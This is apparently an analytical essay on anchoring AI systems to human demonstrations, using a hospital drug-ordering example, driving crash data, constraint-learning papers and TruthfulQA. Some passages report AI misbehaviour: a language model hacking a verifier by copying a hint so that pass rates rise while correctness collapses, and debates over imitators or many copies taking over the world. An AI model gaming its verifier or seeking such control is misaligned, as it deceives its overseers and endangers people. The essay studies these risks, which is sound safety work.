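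Cohen and Hutter also reply that the planner could not protect itself from being changed by training. Some part of the network still has to work out what a person would do, and the planner only decides whether to pass the answer on. During training it always has to pass it on, so a component that always answered "yes" would do just as well. Because the planner has only one usable option, it can't influence how training changes its parameters, and training should gradually turn those parameters to something more useful for prediction. They expect much the same if the planner shares its parameters with the part that imitates. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then loses its ability to identify music when training continues on pictures alone.

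They do not consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how developers build future networks. It also does not establish how quickly training would remove the planner, which matters if training stops before the planner is gone.

### Unable or unwilling?

Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, but perhaps only because nobody has been able to. If so, history is little evidence of what people would do with that ability, or of what a more capable imitator of them would do.

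Suppose the hospital's order form rejects any dose above a certain size. The records contain no larger doses, but this may be because of the form rather than the clinicians' judgement. An imitator will still avoid large doses while its situation resembles the recorded ones, because it copies what people did whatever their reasons. It becomes unreliable when someone removes the limit, because it then has to predict what clinicians would do without it.

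Defenders can reply that most people don't pursue power without limit. Someone who suddenly became rich would be more likely to invest the money than to risk it on becoming a thousand times richer, and a good imitator would act just as cautiously. But some people do pursue as much power as they can get, and an imitator of many people will sometimes imitate them.

Cohen and Hutter's second fact is stronger than the first, because people's refusal to let humanity die out doesn't depend on their lacking the power to end it. Even a tyrant usually wants subjects, and has family and friends. But the second fact protects only against extinction. A permanent dictatorship would also be a catastrophe, and the argument that imitation rules it out relies only on the weaker first fact.

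Cohen and Hutter's own replies also rely partly on inability. In one of the other arguments they reject, an imitator continues a story about an AI taking over the world, and by doing so takes it over. They answer that a human author could describe a takeover only in outline and could not write a plan that worked, so a faithful imitator couldn't either. This is a good answer for an imitator with human abilities, but it offers no reassurance about a more capable system.

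Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, accepts that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. He is still pessimistic because he expects pure imitators never to get far beyond what people have already worked out. He expects developers who want more to turn to systems that choose actions for their results, which he thinks are ruthless by default. A commenter objected that people invented writing and science without examples to copy, so a perfect imitator should be able to do the same. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to new subjects. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) raises the related worry that reward-trained models have no superintelligent AI in their original training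 data, so a model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate how its human-like character would behave.

### Thousands of copies

An act that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when thousands of fast copies do it together. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether large numbers of imitators could police the world and prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion, roughly one to watch each person, would be enough, and thought that a thousand might be. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that a group able to do this could also take over the world. No single person can do that, so the fact that no person has done it is weak evidence that such a group wouldn't.

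Cohen replied that people could keep the copies in check. The operators would control everything the copies observed, could watch them constantly and could easily reward them, which Cohen called "a dictator's dream". On this view, the problem resembles keeping order among many people, which societies have managed before. Dai answered that no known solution is very robust, and that holding so much power might corrupt the operators. Cohen's reply therefore makes safety depend partly on the operators rather than on the imitators alone.

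Copies without any ambition can also cause trouble by all making the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each place one order a day, and clinicians, making mistakes independently, place about 1,000 disastrous orders over 10,000 days, usually on different days. Now suppose copies of one system replace the clinicians, and on one day in 10,000 a shared fault makes every copy place the same disastrous order. The average harm is the same, but all 1,000 disasters happen on one day, when no hospital has the staff or antidotes to cope. Checking each copy separately would not reveal the problem, because each copy's error rate exactly matches the clinicians' rate.

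Cohen's design would help a little here. It trains on many groups of people and picks one to imitate for a while, so different copies could behave like different people. They would still share any errors the underlying model makes about everyone.

### When the closest match is failure

In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that the main advantage of a "copycat", a system that copies its user, is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, which would rule out most catastrophes in a simple way. But real systems can't match people exactly, and the closest match they can manage may be a bad one.

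Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks. People stack them in 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials and knock the pile over in the other 5 per cent. The robot can knock the pile over just as people do, but it needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, which no person ever takes.

If the robot always fails, its KL divergence from human behaviour is

1 × ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats

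If the robot always succeeds slowly, its divergence from human behaviour is infinite, because the probability of a person succeeding slowly is zero. Even one slow success in a thousand trials makes the divergence infinite, so the robot matches human behaviour most closely by failing every time. Failing every time is also the closest match on other measures, because a person would fail in 5 per cent of trials but would never succeed slowly.

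The result would hold even if the probability were slightly above zero. If people took 10 seconds in one trial in a million, slow success would diverge from human behaviour by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and failing would still diverge much less. The closest match would then stack the blocks about once in 50,000 trials. In general, the closest match keeps the human proportions among the actions the system can take and drops all others.

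This can make a system dangerous as well as useless. Suppose the software can place only orders B and D, because A and C require examining the patient. It then matches the clinicians most closely by placing the shortcut B 99.8 per cent of the time and the disastrous order D 0.2 per cent. D becomes 20 times as common as it was, and expected harm rises from 0.15 to about 3.0, even though the system has no reward to pursue and is as close to human behaviour as it can get.

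Cohen responded in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a good predictor will learn every human behaviour it can, and that failures like the robot's come from too little data or a poor approximation. Cohen's preferred measure averages over the human's actions instead of the robot's. In the block-stacking case, it favours no policy over any other, because the robot never succeeds in 3 seconds and so every policy open to it is infinitely far from the human's. Cohen said that wanting the robot simply to solve the task, even slowly, amounts to wishing for safe AI, which would of course be better than imitation.

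*Against mimicry* itself suggests a more practical remedy for physical limits, which is to have people demonstrate by remote control. Someone stacking blocks with the robot's arm would also take about 10 seconds, so stacking them slowly but successfully would become the normal human behaviour. A cautious imitator could also ask for help when it had no good way to act as a person would. Neither remedy is complete, because a system may fall short for reasons that the demonstrator doesn't share, such as a model too small to learn the skill. Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The robot could then earn credit for stacking the blocks slowly, but its designers would again be relying on a proxy reward.

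## The objection that typical is not harmless

Even a perfect imitator of people would copy their bad habits along with their good ones. This doesn't undermine Cohen and Hutter's argument, which concerns a catastrophe that people have never caused. But most harm is more ordinary, and people cause it every day. Critics of anchoring point out that a behaviour model scores actions by how often people do them, without measuring the consequences.

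### What surprisal leaves out

The drug-ordering example shows the problem in four rows.

| Order | Reference probability | Surprisal (nats) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary correct order | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| B: familiar shortcut | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 |
| C: unusual but better plan | 0.0099 | 4.62 | 0 |
| D: disastrous order | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1,000 |

Surprisal is correctly lowest for the ordinary order and highest for the disaster, but it ranks the shortcut and Plan C in the wrong order. Plan C harms nobody, yet its surprisal is 1.62 nats higher than the shortcut's because clinicians choose it about a fifth as often.

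If the proxy scored the shortcut (B) and the better plan (C) equally, a system trained under a KL penalty would take the shortcut five times as often as the better plan, just as the clinicians do, whatever the value of β. To make C as likely as B, the proxy would have to score C 1.62β points higher. The hospital's proxy scores C a point lower, so at β = 1 the system takes the shortcut almost 14 times as often as the better plan.

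Suppose the hospital had the facts backwards, and C does one point of harm while the shortcut does none. The order records and proxy scores would be the same, so training would produce the same system.

Anchoring to frequency therefore lets common harms through and blocks rare benefits. Designers can't fix both errors by adjusting how strict the penalty is. A hard limit of 6 nats on surprisal would forbid only the disaster, D. But any limit low enough to forbid the shortcut also forbids the better plan.

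Both errors are easy to miss. A reviewer who compares the system's orders with the clinicians' will see familiar shortcuts and find nothing odd, and nobody will notice that some patients would have done better on plan C. *Against mimicry* gives a starker example of a blocked benefit, in which a robot can stack blocks only more slowly than any person does. Its designers want it to do something the human never does, so Christiano's post concludes that they should not even wish for a guarantee that it will do only what a human would.

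### From what people do to what they should do

Philosophers have long made a form of this objection. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) warn designers against the naturalistic fallacy, inferring what is right purely from a description of how things are. Their example is the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. A designer could make such an argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, but they reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery.

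*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that more data on people's choices would not show whether those choices were good. Someone making a choice may be acting on a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding. A million more drug orders would give a more precise estimate of how often people skip the check, but would not show whether skipping it is acceptable.

This objection seems logically right, but a safety argument doesn't need logical proof. Everyone at the hospital already agrees that poisoning patients is bad. They need to know whether the orders clinicians commonly place tend to be harmless, which is a factual question with different answers for different kinds of harm.

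### When frequency is evidence of safety

Kim and colleagues describe two machines that learned by copying people. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and posted racist and misogynistic messages after some of them did. Kim and colleagues say the difference is that the pedestrians behaved ethically and the Twitter users did not.

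The pedestrians also had a reason to behave well. Someone who walks on the wrong side immediately bumps into people, feels the bump too, and moves over, whereas people who post abuse suffer very little from it. Kim and colleagues add that the same wheelchair might learn to jostle people if it trained on a crowded New York street. People on foot can keep jostling because it hardly hurts them, but a heavy machine that copied the habit could do much more damage.

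Frequency is good evidence of safety, then, when people see the harm they do, bear some of it and can change their behaviour. A standard model of choice makes this more exact. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use a version of it as a baseline. It assumes that people choose an action more often the more they value it:

π₀(a) = exp(b v(a)) / Z

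Here v(a) is the value of action a to the person choosing, b measures how consistently people choose what they value, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the difference in surprisal between two actions is b times the difference in their value *to the demonstrator*. We can split that value into two parts:

v(a) = u(a) − w h(a)

The first part, u(a), covers everything the person cares about apart from the harm, such as saving time. The second is the harm, h(a), multiplied by its weight w in their decisions. If people never see the harm, or if it falls entirely on strangers, w may be close to zero, and then surprisal contains almost no information about harm.

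Small harms have little effect on how often people choose an action, even when people care about those harms. The disaster D has 9.15 nats more surprisal than the ordinary order A. If D's 1,000 points of harm explained the whole gap, each point would add about 0.009 nats. The shortcut does one point of harm, so harm would account for about 0.009 of its 3 nats, and clinicians' other reasons for taking or avoiding it would far outweigh that effect. The same records can therefore provide a strong warning about a disaster but almost no warning about a bad habit.

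The evidence is weaker still when the harm is delayed, hidden or passed on to someone else. Suppose that one skipped check in 200 leads to an injury worth 200 points, which gives the shortcut its average harm of 1. A clinician who places 1,000 of these orders a year and skips the check 50 times causes an injury about once in four years. The injury may appear weeks later, look like the normal course of the illness, or be treated on another ward, so the shortcut seems to the clinician to work. If a patient collapses within an hour of order D, by contrast, the hospital will investigate and the clinicians will remember. The rarity of order D is therefore some evidence that it is dangerous, but the popularity of the shortcut is very weak evidence that it is safe.

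### What a penalty cannot know about correctness

Swapping the harms of B and C did not change training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. In their model, the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Designers want to make hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely.

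According to the theorem, no method of correcting the training can guarantee this if it relies only on the training record, even if the record contains every prompt, answer, reward, parameter and gradient.

Suppose the accepted answers fall into two groups, X and Y. In one world, X contains the correct answers and Y the hacks, and in a second world the groups are reversed. The verifier accepts both groups in both worlds, so it gives the same rewards, training produces the same record, and any correction based on that record changes the model in the same way. But success requires making Y less likely in the first world and not doing so in the second, so the same correction cannot succeed in both.

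A KL penalty falls under this theorem because it depends only on the policy and its reference. Correct answers and hacks both earn a reward of 1, so under the formula for the ideal anchored policy, training multiplies the reference probability of each by the same factor. Both become more common and rejected answers become less common, but for any one prompt the ratio of correct answers to hacks stays the same as in the reference policy.

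In an appendix, Moya and colleagues also work out what the penalty does achieve. The probability of a hack can differ from its probability under the reference policy by at most

√(KL / 2)

If hacks are rare under the reference policy and the KL divergence is small, hacks stay rare. This is an important point in favour of anchoring, but the bound is loose, since a divergence of just 0.02 nats allows the hack rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Their analysis also shows that if training starts from a reference policy that passes the verifier half the time, the divergence can reach at most 0.5/β, so guaranteeing 0.02 nats or less requires β = 25. At that setting, the ideal anchored policy improves the odds of an accepted answer by only about 4 per cent, which hardly justifies the training.

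The ideal policy is safer than this bound suggests. The ratio of hacks to correct answers stays fixed, so if the reference policy passes half the time on a given prompt, the ideal policy hacks at most twice as often on that prompt, even when β is very small. Real training may not find the ideal policy, because making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

Moya and colleagues tested their analysis on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt included a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's pass rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of its answers that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2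 per cent.

These runs used no KL penalty, so they are not evidence that anchoring fails. If hacks made up the same share of accepted answers on every prompt, an ideally anchored model would have ended between 30.5 and about 44 per cent correct. That would have avoided the collapse, but more than half of the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

Auditing, or checking some accepted answers against the truth, did fix the problem. Moya and colleagues used the audited hacks to estimate which change to the model would make hacks more likely. They removed the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then moved the model in the opposite direction. Correctness rose to 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter of them, about 72 per run. These audits were easy because the right answer was known, but auditing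 a drug order would require someone to follow the patient, perhaps for months.

A defender of anchoring to people should object that the theorem compares two worlds with the same reference policy. If plan C had been the harmful one and clinicians had watched patients suffer from it, they would have ordered it less often, and the reference policy would have been different. Moya and colleagues accept that extra knowledge about a task can rule out some of the possible worlds, and human behaviour may supply such knowledge. It could supply little in their experiment, because the starting model had learned from as many demonstrations of hacking as of correct answers. So the theorem applies fully to harms that don't affect what people do, where w is zero, but a human reference policy can carry some of the missing information about harms that people notice and avoid.

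### What the comparative claim never said

Defenders of the comparative claim can accept nearly all of this. They never said that typical behaviour is harmless, and Taylor's 1/q bound holds whether or not it is.

This reply works, but it means dropping the absolute claim wherever people routinely do damage. The bound is also reassuring for the hospital only if its clinicians do little harm, and the hospital can't tell that from how often they place each order.

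### Reading demonstrations for more than frequency

A more ambitious reply is that designers can learn more from demonstrations than how often people do things. A behaviour model gives a low probability both to actions nobody would want to take and to actions people had good reason to want but refused, although a refusal is much better evidence of danger.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, build a method on this idea. They assume that the demonstrators were pursuing a known reward while obeying an unknown safety rule. The method works as follows:

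1. From the demonstrations, it learns to predict how each action changes the situation.
2. It takes short stretches of a demonstration, varies the actions at random, and predicts what would have happened.
3. It keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator did, counting the reward still to come afterwards.
4. It trains a network to treat those variations as breaking the rule, and the demonstrations as obeying it.

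The justification is a short proof. If a variation had earned more reward without breaking the rule, a perfect demonstrator would have chosen it. No real demonstrator is perfect, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect the proof's conditions to hold exactly. They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks with simulated experts. Systems trained with the learned rule broke the true rule 35 to 97 per cent less often than systems trained with an earlier method, which also had access to 200,000 recorded steps of possibly unsafe behaviour.

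This method would be harder to apply to the hospital's records. Clinicians nearly always choose order A, which scores 5, over order D, which scores 10, and this suggests a rule against D. But they also nearly always pass up order C, which scores 7, so the same reasoning suggests a rule against C, the better plan. The method also treats everything in the records as permitted, and the records contain all four orders. If the designers first deleted the few D orders as mistakes, the method could learn to forbid D, but the shortcut would remain in the records and still count as safe.

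*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) handles rare benefits much better. Its method does not require knowing what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. It describes each demonstrator by a list of averages, such as speed or distance from other cars, and assumes that every safety rule limits some weighted sum of them. If two demonstrators are both within a limit, any blend of their behaviour is too, because its weighted sum lies between theirs. The method therefore allows every blend of the demonstrators' averages and nothing else.

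The system may take an action as often as the safe clinician who takes it most, but no more often. If one safe clinician uses plan C for half of these patients, the system may do so too, even if hardly anyone else uses it. The same limit stops the system from skipping the check more often than the clinician who skips it most. But if that clinician always skips it and the designers have counted them as safe, the system may always skip it too.

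In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left and right at a junction, then used them to train a car to go straight on. The car drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. Sometimes training found no policy within the learned constraints, and the car stood still before the junction. Cars trained with methods that inferred only a reward from the same demonstrations mostly avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

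Lindner and colleagues name the assumption that demonstrations are safe as a main limitation. Newer work often keeps this assumption. For example, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start from demonstrations of a task carried out safely. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, relax the assumption by learning limits that hold only on average, so a few demonstrations may break them. Their method requires a known reward, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a limit or just pursuing a goal. It would tolerate an occasional disaster in the hospital's records, but it would also treat the clinicians' average behaviour as acceptable. Each of these methods needs somebody to vouch for the demonstrations. Audits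 supply this kind of outside information in Moya and colleagues' experiment.

### Carefulness as a warning

People also reveal danger by *how* they act. Someone operating a robot may slow down when another person comes near, which can be observed even if no accident happens. Hanslope and Aitchison used such behaviour to distinguish catastrophes from outcomes that are merely bad, which is difficult when the only evidence is that people avoid both.

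The test environment was a small grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along one edge. For each move, the player chose a direction and a level of carefulness, c. The move went in a random direction instead with probability 1/2^c, so a higher c made it more reliable, but the player also lost more points.

A simplified version shows how a player's level of carefulness reveals the size of the danger. Suppose a player loses one point for each level of carefulness and H points for a fall, and every stray move ends in a fall. Going from level c − 1 to level c reduces the expected loss by H/2^c, so it is worth losing a point only if H is at least 2^c. A player who stops at level 3 must think a fall loses them between 8 and 16 points, and one who goes up to level 9 must think it loses them between 512 and 1,024. Both players might still choose the same direction.

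Hanslope and Aitchison first tried a method that ignored carefulness. With 10,000 simulated runs, it located the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off. When they included carefulness, 100 simulated runs were enough to recover the penalty's severity. One of the two researchers then played the game, holding down a key for longer to show carefulness. Ten of these runs also revealed a severe penalty, although the estimates varied widely.

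This is only a proof of concept. The baseline used a different inference method and different data, so the comparison does not isolate the value of carefulness. The human player knew exactly where the cliff was, and the game recorded carefulness directly. In other settings, designers would have to infer carefulness from something like the speed of a person's actions.

In the hospital, they might use how long a clinician takes to confirm an order. Long pauses over doses close to the lethal range would be a warning about order D, even in records with no D orders. The shortcut would give no such warning, because clinicians take it to save time, skipping a check they do not think they need.

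## How unsafe human demonstrations are

Taylor's limit allows a quantilizer to do up to 1/q times as much harm as people do, which is reassuring only if people do very little. The harm people do is best measured in driving, where police, insurers and regulators have counted crashes for decades.

### How often people crash

In the cities where Waymo runs driverless taxis, human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 250,000 miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo puts the human rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death at 0.21 per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014.

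The true crash rate is higher than the reported rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. The human rate also changes over time. During the pandemic the US death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes to a minority of people who sped, drove while impaired or didn't wear seat belts. A limit set at ten times the human death rate would also have risen by 23 per cent.

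Still, crashes are so rare that the records developers train on contain hardly any. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) used a little over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. Average drivers would have about 0.4 police-reported crashes and about 0.02 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

### Imitators that crash more than their demonstrators

The best pure imitator that Lu and colleagues trained on these demonstrations still hit something or left the road in 2.45 per cent of ten-second test scenes, or about once every seven minutes of driving. Some of these failures are artefacts of the test, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't brake for the imitator. But human carelessness can't explain the rest, since the people in the records almost never crashed.

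The researchers then added a reward that penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. In the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, this reduced the failure rate from 4.21 to 2.59 per cent. Across all scenes, the car trained only by imitation failed slightly less often (2.45 per cent against 2.81) and covered more of the human driver's route (97 per cent against 88).

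In a sample of 40 failures from each system, the imitator clipped something beside it 16 times and left the road 8 times, while the combined system clipped something 8 times and left the road twice. The difference suggests that the reward helped the combined system avoid these failures. Lu and colleagues suspect that the imitator is insensitive to small collisions because nothing in its training explicitly penalises them. A path a few centimetres from the human's counts as nearly perfect, even if it hits a parked car's mirror.

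*Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) reports much higher crash rates at a busy roundabout. Each policy controlled only the speed of a simulated car along a fixed route. The researchers measured closeness as the average distance from the human driver's recorded position at 15 seconds. They tested each policy first in traffic that replayed recorded movements, then in traffic that could react.

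| Training method | Distance from human | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 13.16 m | 86% | 82% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.66 m | 40% | 78% |
| Reward only | 8.13 m | 17% | 40% |
| Reward only, both kinds of traffic | 6.38 m | 17% | 21% |
| Reward and imitation, both kinds of traffic | 4.65 m | 10% | 32% |

The second and third rows show the trade-off in the paper's title, since the imitator stayed closer to human driving but crashed more than twice as often. In the last row, however, the combined policy was as close to the human drivers as the imitator was, to within a centimetre, and had a quarter as many collisions. So closeness on this measure is a poor guide to how often a car crashes.

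When the other cars could react, the combined policy crashed more often than the policy trained on reward alone in the same mixture of traffic (32 per cent against 21). Imitation helped when the other cars behaved as they had in the recordings, but it seems to have increased crashes when they behaved differently.

Koeberle and colleagues point out that common driving data sets generally contain no dangerous demonstrations, so a pure imitator never sees how a person escapes danger. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that good human data are still typically unavailable for rare emergencies, the cases that matter most in safety testing. Driving demonstrations are therefore fairly safe, and an imitator is dangerous mainly where it fails to match them.

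### Driverless cars that crash less than people

A machine can also be much safer than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, compares the crash rates of the company's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates for the same places, vehicle types and road types. The cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). They also injured fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types.

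By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58.

Independent researchers at IIHS reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report real crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) therefore read the reports on 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher.

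These comparisons cover only Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. The human benchmarks also leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The human crash rates used as benchmarks for Waymo's cars include drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Waymo explains that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A car could therefore beat the average driver and still be worse than a good one. The newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference between its cars and human-driven ones. In insurance data covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent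 human-driven models.

Automation alone doesn't produce this result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate, and had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they assessed.

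### If a system is safer than people

Once a system is safer than people, a guarantee relative to people becomes very weak. A 0.1-quantilizer anchored to average drivers could have up to 2.1 serious crashes per million miles, about 200 times Waymo's rate, without breaking its limit. A developer with a record like Waymo's would do better to anchor new software to its old software, which Taylor's proof allows.

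Strict closeness can even count against an improvement, although KL divergence charges very little for removing rare mistakes. Take the hospital's clinicians and remove the shortcut B and the disastrous order D, sharing their probability between A and C in proportion. Expected harm falls from 0.15 to zero, and the divergence from the clinicians is

−ln(0.94 + 0.0099) = 0.051 nats

Suppose another system behaves almost exactly as the clinicians do, but makes the disastrous error in one order in a hundred instead of one in ten thousand. Its divergence from the clinicians is only 0.036 nats, yet its expected harm is about 10, which is 67 times theirs. By this measure, it is still closer to the clinicians than the system that does no harm.

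This also suggests that a car could be far safer than people and still drive much as they do. Crashes make up so little of human driving that a policy could avoid them all and change very little else. A designer who wants safety should therefore use closeness to limit new risks, but leave the system free to avoid risks that human drivers already take. Penalising the system for failing to match everything people do, including their mistakes, would discourage it from avoiding those risks.

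A defender of anchoring could answer that Waymo can count crashes over hundreds of millions of miles, and that closeness to human behaviour is meant for cases where nobody can count the harms. This is a good reason to value closeness before deployment, or against harms that must not happen even once, but not to keep insisting on it once the outcomes have been measured.

### Errors in prescribing and treatment

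Clinicians' records contain far more mistakes than drivers' records. In *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009), hospital pharmacists in north-west England checked 124,260 medication orders and found 11,077 errors, or 8.9 per hundred orders. Fewer than 2 per cent of the errors were potentially lethal, which is at most about 18 per 10,000 orders.

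Most of these errors resemble the shortcut B more than the disaster D, but potentially lethal ones may be more common than in the drug-ordering example. If clinicians placed order D ten times in 10,000 instead of once, their expected harm would rise from 0.15 to 1.05 per order, and the limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm would rise to 10.5.

A pharmacist may correct an error on an order form before it harms a patient, so the hospital has to decide whether to train a model on the orders as clinicians first wrote them or on the corrected versions. A model trained on the corrected orders copies the combined work of clinicians and pharmacists, and so learns fewer of the errors. If pharmacists catch nine in ten disastrous orders, order D is ten times rarer in the corrected records. A model trained on the original orders would need the same pharmacist checks to be as safe as the hospital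 already is.

Treatment decisions are harder to judge, because a patient may die after good care or recover after bad care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a policy on hospital records to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. In records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations. This doesn't establish that following the policy would have saved lives, because nobody had used it to treat those patients, and clinicians may have agreed with it most often about the patients who were easiest to treat.

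Staying near clinicians' choices helps with one part of this problem, which is estimating from past records how a new policy would have done. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, each of whom needed five decisions. If clinicians chose the policy's preferred option half the time at each step, about 312 patients received exactly the treatment it recommends. If they chose it a tenth of the time, the expected number is 0.1, and the records contain almost no direct evidence about the policy.

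Closeness here improves the evaluation but does not make the treatment safer. A policy that repeats a common harmful habit is easy to evaluate because many patients have received the same treatment. Safety improves only if the hospital then rejects policies that did badly and does not rely on those it cannot check.

### Common falsehoods in text

Language models learn from text by people who believed many false things and sometimes lied. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of them, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

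Those models are long out of date, but the direction of the result is still relevant to the argument about closeness. Larger models usually predict human text better, and here they also produced more falsehoods. If people often follow a question with a myth, a good imitator has to do so too. More accurate imitation then makes the model wrong more often, whereas in Koeberle and colleagues' simulations a more accurate copy of the drivers would presumably have crashed less.

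Lin and colleagues chose questions that invite false answers, and most of what people write concerns other things, so the 58 per cent doesn't estimate how much human writing is false. The human score doesn't measure how truthful the training text is either, because a person answering a test question is trying to be right, while someone writing a story or an advertisement may not be. A reference policy built from everything people write therefore differs from one built from their careful answers, although both are based on human behaviour.

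### Choosing better demonstrations

Designers can try to improve the reference policy before anchoring anything to it. They can copy only experts, remove bad records, or give records with good outcomes more weight in training.

In Dornan and colleagues' study, consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, made errors in 5.9 per cent of their orders, against 8.9 per cent for doctors overall, so copying only consultants would remove only about a third of the errors. It would do less to prevent rare disasters, because the hospital can't tell which doctors are prone to them. If one order in 10,000 is disastrous, a clinician who places 1,000 orders a year makes a disastrous one every ten years on average, so nearly all clinicians make none in any given year.

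Filtering by outcome works well for harms that show up at once. If every D order is followed by a collapse that someone records, deleting those orders removes D from the data. But filtering barely reduces the shortcut, which rarely causes harm. Suppose again that one skipped check in 200 leads to an injury. Deleting every order that led to an injury then removes only one shortcut in 200, so the shortcut's share of the records falls from 5 per cent to 4.98 per cent. Giving those records less weight instead of deleting them changes the share even less.

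Filtering by outcome can also remove good decisions along with bad ones. If clinicians reserve the better plan C for their sickest patients, more of those patients will do badly whatever treatment they receive. To avoid discarding those good decisions, the hospital would have to compare patients who were equally ill.

A reviewer who checks what the clinician *did* can remove the shortcut completely, but only after someone has decided that skipping the check is wrong. By then the designers could simply forbid it. Reviewing is most useful for bad acts that people can recognise but can't describe in a rule, such as misleading answers.

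Lu and colleagues tested one kind of selection on a large scale. They scored recorded driving scenes by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, then used behavioural cloning to train the same simple imitator on different portions of the data.

| Training data | Ten-second scenes | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 6.4 million | 9.74% | 4.35% |
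| Hardest tenth | 400,000 | 5.79% | 3.64% |
| Hardest hundredth | 40,000 | 7.66% | 6.85% |

With one sixteenth of the data, the imitator failed about 40 per cent less often in the hardest scenes and also improved on ordinary ones. When the data was cut to the hardest hundredth, the imitator lost part of its improvement in the hardest scenes and all of its improvement on ordinary ones. Discarding too much data therefore worsens performance, because an imitator needs many examples to learn what drivers care about.

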